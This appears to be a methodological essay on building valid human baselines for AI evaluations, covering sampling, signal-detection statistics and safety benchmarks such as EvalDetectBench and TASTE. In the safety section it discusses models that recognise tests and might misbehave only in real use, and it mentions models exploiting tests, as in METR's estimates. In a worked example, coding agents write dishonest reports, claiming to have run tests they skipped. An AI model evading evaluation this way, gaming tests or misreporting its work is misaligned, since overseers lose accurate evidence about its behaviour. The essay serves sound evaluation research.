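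Xu and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between counting answers and counting items. They separately analysed the 122 test questions on which the model was least confident. Using 366 individual human answers, three per question, they found that all three ways of combining people with AI were significantly better than AI alone (p < .001). When they used one majority verdict per question, none of the differences was significant. The two analyses don't test quite the same thing, because majority voting also changes human accuracy. But the first accounted only for differences in question difficulty, not for variation between questions in how much combining people with AI helped, so its p-values are probably too small.

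The number of people also matters. For a claim about people in general, a study of many people who each judge fewer messages is far more useful than a study of one person who judges many. If one person judges 200 messages of each kind, their d′ has a margin of ± 0.28, but that margin applies only to them. If 20 people each judge 25 of each kind, each individual d′ is very uncertain, but the group's average has a margin of about ± 0.3, assuming true ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5. That margin applies to the population the 20 people came from.

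### What an average of eight listeners hides

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) reports each listener's score separately, with the number of items and a 95% interval. In the simpler task, a judge heard a synthetic voice say a sentence in one of two emotional tones, such as anger or sadness, then chose which of two replies suited the speaker. The words were the same in both tones, so the right reply depended only on the voice.

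Seven students judged 50 items each and scored 54%, 58%, 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 72%. An author of the paper judged 25 items and got all of them right. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 65.3%, which Miller and colleagues accurately describe as roughly on par with the median listener. But whether it beat the average listener depends on the average used, since the median of the eight scores is 63% and the mean is 67%. Without the author's score, the mean and median are both about 62%.

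Chance alone could explain the spread in the seven students' scores, though Miller and colleagues suggest that the wide range reflects differences in listeners' sensitivity, language background and attention. If all seven had the same ability, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 6.9 percentage points on 50 items each. The actual standard deviation was 5.8, so the student who scored 72% may be no better than the one who scored 54%.

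The author, however, got all 25 items right, and a listener with the students' average ability would have less than one chance in 100,000 of doing that. The author hadn't created this task but knew what the study was about, so wasn't a typical listener. Still, the perfect score shows that a well-prepared person can hear the difference in tone almost every time. The 63% baseline describes students whom the researchers recruited informally. Readers who saw only that average wouldn't know that a model matching it could be far below what people can do with practice.

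In the harder task, judges followed a whole conversation and had to work out what had frustrated the speaker. Five listeners scored between 87.5% and 93.9%, while no model's interval extended above 57.6%. Even the listener who judged only 26 items had an interval that started at 71%. With a gap this large, a few dozen trials per person are enough to show that these listeners did better than the models.

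### Repeated runs of one model

Researchers often run a model several times on the same test and report the spread of its scores next to the spread across people, although the two spreads measure different things.

Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice*, tested whether people and models could work out what a speaker implied by a remark in Slovene. In one story, a city dweller says of her holiday in a forest cabin, "It was so green", meaning she didn't enjoy it. Fifty-seven volunteers answered 50 questions each and were right 84% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between people. GPT-5, prompted in Slovene, was right 81% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2 points over three runs.

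Much of the spread between people's scores comes from the short test, since 57 people of identical ability would differ by about 5 points if each answered 50 random questions. GPT-5 answered 240 questions per run, which leaves less room for chance, and they were the same 240 each time, while people received different selections. The smaller spread in its scores therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is three times as consistent as people.

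Neither spread is the margin of error for the comparison. The average of 57 people is much more certain than any one person's score, and differences between people give it a margin of about ± 1.6 points. GPT-5's three runs don't show how its score would vary on other questions. With 240 questions, that margin is about ± 5 points, so its three-point deficit could easily be due to chance. Brglez and Vintar reasonably call the two practically on par. They also sent out 79 questionnaires and got 57 back. If the people who found the questions hardest gave up, the baseline is too high, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

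Repeated runs of a model sample only that model's randomness, while different people bring different knowledge and blind spots. The sample a study needs therefore depends on its claim. To show that GPT-5 matches typical Slovene speakers, a study needs many speakers but only one model, run enough times to average out its randomness. To show that language models in general match Slovene speakers, it also needs a sample of models, and twenty runs of GPT-5 would count as only one model in that sample.

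### Error bars for language-model scores

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

(σ_I² + σ_W² ÷ K) ÷ n

where σ_I² is the variance between questions in the model's chance of a right answer, and σ_W² is the average variance between runs on the same question. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Once K is large enough to make that term small, only new questions will help. Miller also recommends comparing models question by question, as in the paired comparison above, and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Between Xu and colleagues' participants and GPT-5-mini the correlation was at the lower edge of that range, so evaluators who compare people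 with models shouldn't count on the same savings.

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that standard errors that allow for such groups can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. If questions come in groups of m and the scores within a group correlate at r, then n questions are worth only

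n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, tested models on 544 easy questions, which they wrote as 136 families of four close variants. With a correlation of .5 within families, the 544 questions would carry as much information as about 218 unrelated ones.

Grouping can also make an ordinary standard error too large. In the simpler audio task, the 378 items came from 189 sentences, each in two tones with the same two replies to choose from. A judge who ignored the tone and always chose the more polite reply would get exactly one item in each pair right, so the scores within a pair would be negatively correlated. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the correlation rather than assume it.

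Miller's basic error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that this approximation makes the intervals too narrow on small benchmarks. For example, the audio study's author answered all 25 items correctly, and the usual formula gives 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that a future mistake is impossible. The Wilson interval, which Miller, Chandra and Saligrama used, runs from 86.7% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely is almost the same. Bowyer and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, which are no harder to calculate. Their advice is especially important for human baselines, because individual people seldom answer more than a few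 dozen items.

### Items chosen because a judge failed

A large sample doesn't correct for a choice of items that favours the person or the model. Suppose a person and a model each get 950 of 1,000 questions right and make their mistakes on different questions. If evaluators build a test from the 50 questions the model got wrong, the person will score 100% and the model 0% on their original answers. The model may do somewhat better on a second attempt, because some of its errors were due to chance, but the test will still make two equally accurate judges look very different.

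Kelly and colleagues used a mild version of this filter. Each original question had to draw at least one wrong answer from five models that tried it four times each. Reviewers also kept only questions that people could solve easily and on which a model's failure would look absurd. Both steps favoured people. But even an easy question can draw an error in 20 attempts. If models get a question right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing the filter. This helps explain why the five best models could still answer 96% to 98% of the finished questions correctly on a single try.

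The filter suits the study's purpose, which was to measure how reliably models handle easy questions. When models had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. But people are inconsistent too, and a person who answers 98% of such questions correctly, with errors at random, would get all four variants in a family right only 92% of the time. Kelly and colleagues' results therefore support claims about how reliable models are, but showing that people are more reliable would require holding them to the same standard on questions that weren't selected because models got them wrong.

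Humanity's Last Exam, which includes tasks such as translating ancient Palmyrene script, had a stricter filter. It excluded questions that leading models could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026). This filter partly caused the models' low scores at the time, so those scores can't show how far the models were behind people on expert questions in general.

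The selection of questions can also favour AI. Xu and colleagues looked for datasets on which AI did much better than ordinary people, because they wanted to know whether people could still contribute when the AI was stronger. GPT-5-mini's lead of 19.0 percentage points over the majority of participants is partly a result of that choice. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, its lead was only 2.5 points. The model and the participant pool were the same, so most of the change must be due to the selection of questions.

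### When the right answer always comes first

Answer order can also spoil an otherwise adequate sample. Xu and colleagues drew on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers. The data file stored the right answer first, and the researchers showed the options in that order, so "Option 1" was always correct.

Xu and colleagues checked whether this had affected the answers. People chose Option 1 in 38.2% of 513 answers on GPQA Diamond, compared with 20.9% of 1,618 answers on other multiple-choice questions. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and they treated it as a sign of position bias that was too weak to dominate the answers.

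But the comparison can't show a position bias. Option 1 is always the correct answer on GPQA Diamond, so 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy. Unbiased people who knew some of the answers could produce that figure, as could people who knew nothing and favoured the first option. The 20.9% doesn't show which explanation is right, because the other questions had between two and eleven options, so guessing wouldn't necessarily produce 25%. Participants probably didn't learn that Option 1 was always correct, since they answered only one or two GPQA questions each on average, mixed in with other tasks. The model's 68.2% is equally hard to interpret.

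Leaving out GPQA Diamond, which supplied 88 of the 952 test questions, reduces the model's overall lead only from 19.0 to 18.5 points. But the study has no usable human baseline for graduate-level science. Adding participants wouldn't have provided one, but showing the answer options in random order would have, with the same number of trials.

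## Human comparisons in AI safety evaluations

AI developers use evaluations to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, sorts many of its tests by the decision they inform, such as whether the model has "High" or "Critical" capabilities in biology. Comparisons with people can inform these decisions too. A model that matches experts at a dangerous task could give novices expert help, and one that matches experts at safety research might take over some of that research. In either case, a faulty human baseline can lead to a bad decision.

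### Choosing the better safety proposal

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can judge AI safety research. A model reads two research proposals and gives the probability that the first is better. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

The human participants were ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and again after discussing it with a partner. They had about six minutes per proposal for the first step and four for the second.

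Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research, so the answer key consists of these researchers' opinions. A pair could enter the benchmark only if one researcher had scored both proposals, felt strongly confident after the discussion, and gave one of them at least two points more than the other. That researcher's preference became the right answer. Only six of the ten researchers supplied any answers. Three of them supplied 79 of the 92, so the expert judgment in the benchmark is mostly theirs, and one of those three supplied 38.

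### Where the 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues used existing scores to estimate how well researchers would have done on the test that the models took. No researcher took the test itself. Each proposal had two scores from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference set the correct answer. For most pairs, the estimate was made by drawing one of these scores at random for each proposal and checking whether the preferred proposal scored higher. It did 77.4% of the time on 85 pairs. The other seven pairs ended in ties.

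This procedure treats people and models differently in several ways. Leaving out ties helps the people slightly, because the models could not declare a tie. Giving half credit for each tie would lower the human figure to about 75%. The researchers also scored proposals separately, while the models saw them side by side. But when the models scored one proposal at a time, Fable 5 still got 58%, so the format doesn't explain the gap.

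A bigger problem is that the 77% describes researchers who had discussed the proposals, and the study doesn't show how well a researcher working alone would do on the same 92 pairs. Across all the pairs of proposals written for the same question, researchers who hadn't yet talked to anyone agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. The models had no partner, but they could reason for longer, and Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

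Baig and colleagues used the same ratings to show that their filters raised agreement and to calculate the 77%, so a new group of researchers might agree less. Some filter of this kind is hard to avoid, because a benchmark needs an answer key that more than one expert would accept. But the result applies only to pairs on which at least one researcher had a strong and confident preference.

The 77% isn't a ceiling either. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and that every researcher independently identifies it with the same probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

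q² + (1 − q)² = .77

which makes q about .87. A judge who always picked the better proposal would then match the labels 87% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that matches 60% of the labels picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. If these assumptions are roughly right, noise in the labels makes the gap between researchers and Fable 5 look smaller than it is, at 17 points instead of 23.

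### Is 60% better than guessing?

A judge who guessed on 92 pairs would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Fable 5 got about 55 right. A guesser would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and would score at least that far from 46 in either direction about 8% of the time.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models, and the best of 19 guessers would usually score above chance too. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would be about a one in two chance that at least one got 55 or more right. The scores as a whole also fit guessing, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, close to the 5.2 expected from pure guessing. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence that any one of these models judges proposals better than another.

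Even these calculations are generous, because the pairs overlap. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of those appear in ten pairs each. A model can therefore gain many points if it happens to share the researchers' view of those four. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test, scored 56% overall but 40% on the 52 pairs without those four proposals, so it got about three-quarters of the other 40 right.

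Removing the four proposals changes the comparison with people as well. The intervals below treat the remaining pairs as independent.

| | All 92 pairs | 52 pairs without the four proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% (50% to 69%) | 62% (48% to 74%) |
| Researchers (estimate) | 77% (67% to 85%) | 70% (57% to 81%) |
| Gap, in percentage points | 17 ± 13 | 8 ± 18 |

The researchers are ahead by more than the margin of error on the full set, but they might not be ahead at all on the smaller set. Much of the evidence for a gap therefore depends on four proposals. The smaller set doesn't rule out a gap, because it has fewer pairs.

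Prompt wording matters about as much as the choice of model. In the main test, models had to predict what a particular researcher thought. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, which is closer to what the researchers gave, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Hiding the research question that a pair of proposals was meant to answer raised the models' scores by 17 percentage points, though this test used only 18 pairs, so the gain amounts to about three pairs. Both the researchers and the models had been told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models dwelt on it anyway.

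In the main test, all 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Random guessing gives a score of 39% or less, or 61% or more, about one time in twenty, so none of these scores rules out guessing. A score reliably below chance would mean that the model could tell the proposals apart but preferred the ones researchers liked less. A test of this size could also easily miss a modest ability, because detecting a true accuracy of 60% with 80% power takes about 195 independent pairs.

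### Telling a test from real use

A safety evaluation is less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of AI systems, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chatbot conversations.

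A model reads one transcript and answers up to five binary questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation and whether someone needed the result for a real task. Its score for the transcript is the share of its answers that point to an evaluation. The AUC from these scores ranged from .76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to .89 for Claude Opus 4.6. With 746 transcripts, the margins of error are about ± .02 to ± .03, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference between the best and worst models.

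The choice of questions affects the result. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions. For each model, they tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one. Using a fixed set of five questions that earlier researchers had picked for a different model lowered the AUC by up to .08. The best and worst models differ by .13, so badly matched questions could make a good model look mediocre.

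Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions produced by the same six models. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, even though all the sessions came from real use. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as most like real use. If the evaluation transcripts in a test come from one model and the real ones from another, a judge can therefore do well by recognising the writer rather than the situation. Having the judge rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend taking the real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge, and they offer a statistical correction for when that is impossible.

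Judges could also use a transcript's format as a shortcut. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest are longer tasks in which a model uses tools. A judge who labeled every chat an evaluation and everything else real would get an AUC of .60 without considering the content. That is far below .89, but it means that .50 isn't quite the right baseline for the full set. Calculating separate AUCs for chats and longer tasks would remove the problem.

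AUC also leaves out the criterion. Li and colleagues chose it partly for this reason, since a question that makes a model more inclined to answer "evaluation" for every transcript leaves the AUC unchanged. For many of the benchmarks, three leading models gave evaluation transcripts an average score above .83, but in the experiment with six writers, which used two questions, real sessions averaged about .5. The two figures come from different transcripts and questions, so they don't give an exact d′. They do suggest that models readily answer "evaluation" when asked, and that a high benchmark score proves little without the score for real use.

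### What a human group would need

EvalDetectBench ranks models against each other. Adding people would show whether someone reading the transcripts can see the clues. If people scored .65 where Claude Opus 4.6 scored .89, an evaluator couldn't trust their own impression that a test looked realistic.

The result of a human baseline would depend heavily on who took part. People who build evaluations for a living would recognise famous benchmark questions at once, as models may because the questions appeared in their training data, but typical chatbot users wouldn't. Evaluators need evaluation builders to find out whether test designers could spot the clues that something is a test, and typical users to support a claim about people in general.

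People would also need to answer the same five questions about each transcript, so that the evaluator could combine their answers into a score in the same way as the models' answers. A single yes-or-no answer per transcript allows only an accuracy score, and an unbiased person with the same d′ as a model with an AUC of .89 would have an accuracy of only about .81.

Practice is harder to equalise. The models never saw the right answers, but Li and colleagues used those for a fifth of the transcripts to choose each model's questions. The closest human equivalent would be to let people practise on that fifth, then choose the best questions for each person in the same way. Giving people feedback would also teach them something the models had no chance to learn. Evaluators could run the test with and without feedback and report both results, but they should score everyone only on the remaining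 transcripts.

The number of readers needed is manageable. Suppose each person reads 50 evaluation transcripts and 50 real ones. One person's AUC would have a margin of error of nearly ± .08, too wide to separate that person from most of the models. With 20 people, the margin on their average would be about ± .03, if true ability varies between people with a standard deviation of .05. The main difficulty would be reading time, because a coding session can be very long. Shortening the sessions would help, but then the models should get the shortened versions too.

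### Experts and models in AI research

Some evaluations give experts and models the same practical work. AI research is an important case because a model that speeds up the development of its successors could leave less time for safety work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has an "AI Self-Improvement" section alongside sections on biology and cybersecurity.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and learn from the results. In each of its eight open-ended research tasks, the model decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding system carries them out. Every model uses the same coding system so that programming skill doesn't affect the score. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time, whichever comes first.

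Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the baseline. This is a higher bar than the average expert's result. If experts' results on a task follow a normal curve, the best of two is typically at about the 70th percentile and the best of three at about the 80th. A model that matches this baseline therefore does better than most experts of the kind Sherburn recruited. The bar also rises with the number of attempts, so it is harder for a model to beat on tasks that more experts tried.

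The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the baseline with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computing to reach the experts' score. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true saving could be anywhere from 13% to 77%. The eight tasks are also a small sample of AI research.

The choice of measure affects the trend even more. The leading models have doubled their performance about every three months since December 2025, as measured by the compute multiplier. Their performance as measured by final scores has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Over a year, the first rate would multiply performance by 16 and the second by less than two. Both rates can describe the same runs because progress on a research task usually slows over time. An expert may gain very little in the second half of a run, so a model that is slightly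 ahead throughout can reach the expert's final score in half the time. A company that set a safety threshold on the compute multiplier would therefore reach it much sooner than a company that used final scores.

"Above the human baseline" can mean something different in other evaluations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model has surpassed human parity in how few actions it needs. The baseline is the median person, according to R&D World, and the model used fewer actions on 96% of the levels it completed. Counting only completed levels can overstate the performance of a system that fails the hard ones. That is very unlikely to have happened here, because the model scored 99.9% with the same setup, which included OpenAI software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The result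 is solid, but beating the median player of a game is a much lower bar than beating the best of several experts at their own work.

Anthropic makes a third kind of comparison in its work on AI agents that do alignment research. The agents looked for ways to reduce failures such as deception in other models, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Choosing the best of several methods raises a score, just as choosing the best expert does, so the size of such a lead depends on how many ideas each side could try. The result is consistent with the near-chance scores on TASTE because the agents could measure whether a method worked, while a model reading two proposals has to judge them before anyone has run an experiment.

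### When a threshold rests on a weak baseline

A poor human baseline can lead a company to restrict a model that isn't dangerous or release one that is. Which error occurs depends on whether the baseline overstates or understates human performance, and on whether the ability being tested is dangerous or protective.

| | Baseline too low, so the model looks better than it is | Baseline too high, so the model looks worse than it is |
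|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability, such as helping to make a pathogen | False alarm | False reassurance |
| Protective ability, such as judging safety research | False reassurance | Needless caution |

A baseline will be too low if the experts are rushed, work outside their specialty or lack their usual reference works, as may have been the case for the physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis study. It will be too high to represent a typical expert if it pools many people's answers or takes the best of several attempts. If a company used TASTE to decide whether a model could screen research proposals, underestimating the researchers would be the dangerous mistake, because the model could seem ready when it wasn't. In a test of biological skills, the danger would lie in overestimating the virologists, which could make a hazardous model seem safe.

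Chance alone can make a model look as good as experts when it is worse, or worse when it is better. Suppose experts correctly answer 60% of the questions in some dangerous field on average, and their abilities have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An evaluator tests five of them on 20 questions each and the model on 100. If the model is eight points worse than the average expert, it has about a one in six chance of matching or beating the measured baseline. If it is eight points better, it has about the same chance of falling short. With 20 experts and 400 questions for the model, the chance of each error falls to about 3%. A larger sample would not correct the bias from testing experts without their usual tools.

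The model's own score can also be too low, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets no credit for it, even if it could have answered correctly. In the tests described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio used several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards, so that refusals couldn't hide what the model was able to do. A single score from the public version would have mixed the model's ability with its refusals. SecureBio also tested the safeguards separately and found that an early version with some of them switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time.

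SecureBio summarised the model's biological abilities by comparing them with those of earlier models, and found mixed changes and no clear jump. This kind of comparison is easy and precise because evaluators can give both models the same questions as often as they like. But it shows only whether the risk has changed. If evaluators judged an earlier model safe using a weak human baseline, they repeat the mistake each time they judge a later model safe because it is "about the same".

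A model that recognises tests could make the problem worse. It might misbehave only when it is almost sure that it is in real use, and wrongly reach that conclusion in 1% of evaluations. Under the equal-variance assumption, such a model could misbehave in about 9% of real cases if it told evaluations from real use with an AUC of .76, and in about 28% if the AUC were .89. Evaluators would see a 1% failure rate in both cases. The 9% and 28% figures are upper limits for models with those AUCs, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and EvalDetectBench does not show that the models would act on what they noticed.

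Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, 300 trials with no failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. A human baseline doesn't remove this limit, because if people also had no failures in 300 trials, their true failure rate could still differ severalfold from the model's.

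Finally, a company has to decide what to do when a result is inconclusive. In the example with five experts, the difference between the model and the baseline has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The company could add safeguards only when the model is clearly better than the experts, which would require a lead of 16 points, or it could add them unless the model is clearly worse, which would require a deficit of 16 points. The choice of rule determines whether the company adds safeguards for any result in the 32-point range between those scores, regardless of the model's true ability. Under the first rule, a company could make its models look safer by running a smaller study, because a wider margin makes it harder to show that the model is better. Under the second, a company that wants to avoid unnecessary safeguards has a reason to pay for a good baseline.

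## Standards for a valid comparison

There is plenty of recent advice on sampling, statistics and record-keeping for human baselines, but very little on response bias. Much of the advice is also provisional. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

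In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked what researchers disclose when they ask people to judge AI-written text. They read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and looked for 20 details that another team would need to repeat or interpret the study. The median paper reported only seven, even though any mention of a detail counted. Most papers reported how many texts were judged (85%) and how many people judged them (77%), with medians of 170 texts and three people. Only about half included the instructions, 9% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

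The people in those studies were grading models, not being compared with them, but a human baseline needs the same details, plus some that the audit left out. None of the 37 questions Mei and colleagues asked about each paper concerned hits, false alarms or response bias, although 26% of the papers asked people for binary judgments. A paper could therefore report all 20 details without letting readers tell whether a judge was strict or simply bad at the task.

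RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, including the models that developers must evaluate under the EU's AI Act. It arranges its suggestions by stage, from design through implementation and execution to documentation. Its summary lists three goals: internal validity (the study supports its conclusion about the cases tested), external validity (the conclusion holds elsewhere) and reproducibility. The summary doesn't mention response bias, which threatens internal validity if ignored.

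The most detailed of the three documents is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which has 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plan before collecting data, score both groups by the same criteria, report everyone they exclude, and normally require a p-value below .005 for a new claim about AI's effects. These rules also suit human baselines, even though the trials they were written for don't compare people with models. But none of the guidelines deals with response bias, which can distort a trial's results. If people with an AI assistant find more errors in a document, they may only have become more willing to call things errors. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

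### Stating the claim and choosing the people

Suppose a company uses AI agents to write software. Each agent ends its work with a report, and some reports are dishonest. For example, an agent may report that it ran all the tests when it skipped half. The company wants to know whether a model can spot dishonest reports as well as experienced engineers can.

The evaluators should first write down the claim they hope to make, leaving the results blank. The trial guidelines include a similar template for trials. A version for human baselines could read: "On [items], [model and settings] told [targets] from [non-targets] better than [people] by [difference in d′, with interval], when both had [conditions]." To fill in everything except the result, the evaluators have to make most of the design decisions.

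The people in the human baseline must represent the group that the claim is about. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but the company's claim is about the engineers who would otherwise check the reports. The evaluators therefore recruit engineers with at least five years' experience of reviewing code. They recruit from several firms because colleagues from one team might share the same habits.

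Evaluators also need to decide in advance whose answers to exclude. For *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well models plan experiments that remove parts of an AI system to see what each part does, researchers recruited 15 doctoral students to plan experiments for one paper each. They excluded five who didn't show that they understood the task or the paper. This is understandable, but removing weak answers after the test raises the human score relative to the model's unless the same rule applies to the model's answers. A short qualifying test beforehand avoids the problem. If evaluators exclude anyone later, they should report the results with and without those people.

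### Choosing the format and the items

The company will check reports one at a time, so the evaluators choose a single-item test. Forced choice would be better if engineers normally chose between two reports, or if the company cared only about sensitivity and could set the model's criterion later.

The dataset contains 250 dishonest and 250 honest reports. Both kinds come from the same three agents and the same sorts of task, and are similar in length, so a judge can't succeed by noticing the agent's style or flagging long reports.

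The evaluators also have to define "dishonest". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of recommended evaluation practice, warns that a concept validated on people may not apply to AI systems. With a person, dishonesty implies an intention to deceive, which nobody can read directly from an agent's log. The evaluators therefore call a report dishonest if it describes a step that the log shows the agent never took. This definition gives them an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it narrows what they can claim, because a report can mislead without describing an invented step.

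The study divides 500 reports at random into ten batches, each with 25 dishonest and 25 honest reports. The model judges all ten batches, but a different engineer judges each one, so that no engineer has to read more than 50 reports.

### Matching the conditions

Humans and AI models should get the same instructions, with as few changes as possible. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) does this well. It gave GPT models the instructions that people had followed to rate metaphors in the original studies. The paper removed practical details, such as which key to press, and added an instruction to answer with the rating alone. Listing the changes, as it does, lets readers judge whether any of them could have affected the results.

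The instructions should also say how common dishonest reports are and how much each kind of error matters. Laubrock concluded that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together, and compared models only on identical prompts. Here, the evaluators tell everyone that about half the reports are dishonest and that both kinds of error count equally.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, but identical conditions can still favour one side. A limit of six minutes per report may constrain an engineer but not a model that reads the files in seconds. A ban on searching may reduce people's performance more than a model's, as it probably did for the physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis study. Limits on computing can also hold a model back. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*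 (2026) cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

OpenAI recommends deciding which of two claims the evaluation should support. To show what a system can do at its best, evaluators should give it the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably choose. To show that one system outperforms another under shared conditions, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget. This advice concerns comparisons between AI systems, but it also applies to comparisons between people and AI. A company comparing the best performance of engineers and a model should give each side the setup that suits it and say so in the claim.

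In the honesty study, the engineers and the model both get the task, the finished code and the agent's report, and both can run the code. Engineers work in their usual editor, while the model works through a command line. Neither sees the agent's log. The engineers can't use AI tools, so the evaluators have to include "without AI assistance" in their claim. The evaluators then run a small pilot to help set the time and token limits, giving a few engineers more time and the model more tokens until the extra resources stop improving the judgments. If scores are still rising when the money runs out, OpenAI recommends describing the result as performance under that budget.

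Practice is easier to match. Before the test, engineers work through ten practice reports with the correct answers, and the model gets the same ten reports and answers in its prompt.

Incentives can't be the same for people and models. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found that mentioning payment in the prompt did not significantly change language models' performance, whereas people may try harder for money. The study attributes this to models having no effort to adjust, since each query triggers a fixed process. For models that reason before answering, the closest equivalent to effort is probably how much reasoning the settings allow. The evaluators therefore pay engineers a bonus for accuracy and give the model a generous reasoning budget. The bonus has to reward correct answers on honest and dishonest reports equally, because a bonus only for catching dishonest reports would shift the engineers'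 criterion toward calling reports dishonest.

Tools also create opportunities for cheating. A model that can run code might find the agent's log on the same computer and read the answer there. OpenAI advises evaluators to look for such shortcuts in samples from every test. It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator that estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours of human work to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the test.

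### Fixing the questions and the analysis in advance

For each report, engineers and the model answer "Is this report dishonest?" and then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is to be dishonest.

The evaluators write down the analysis before anyone judges a report. They will calculate d′ for the engineer and the model in each batch, take the difference, and average the ten differences. Every batch has a different engineer and different reports, so the spread of the differences reflects variation in both. Because the engineer and the model judge the same batches, the correction for rates of 0 and 1 affects them similarly.

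If all the engineers had read the same reports, the evaluators would need a more complex method, such as a mixed model, which estimates several sources of variation together. NIST applied models of this type to the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The evaluators also decide that a difference in d′ of less than 0.5 would be too small to affect the company's choice. Suppose their pilot suggests that the differences will vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.55. Twelve engineers would give them about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5. They can find only ten, which lowers the chance to about 70%. Meeting the stricter p-value threshold of .005 in the trial guidelines would take about 70% more data than meeting the usual .05, so they keep .05 and say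 so in the plan.

### The counts and what they permit

The table gives invented results. Each engineer judged 25 dishonest and 25 honest reports, and a hit is a dishonest report that the judge called dishonest.

| Batch | Engineer: hits | Engineer: false alarms | Model: hits | Model: false alarms | Engineer's d′ | Model's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 2 | 20 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 22 | 12 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
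| 3 | 20 | 6 | 25 | 10 | 1.48 | 2.31 |
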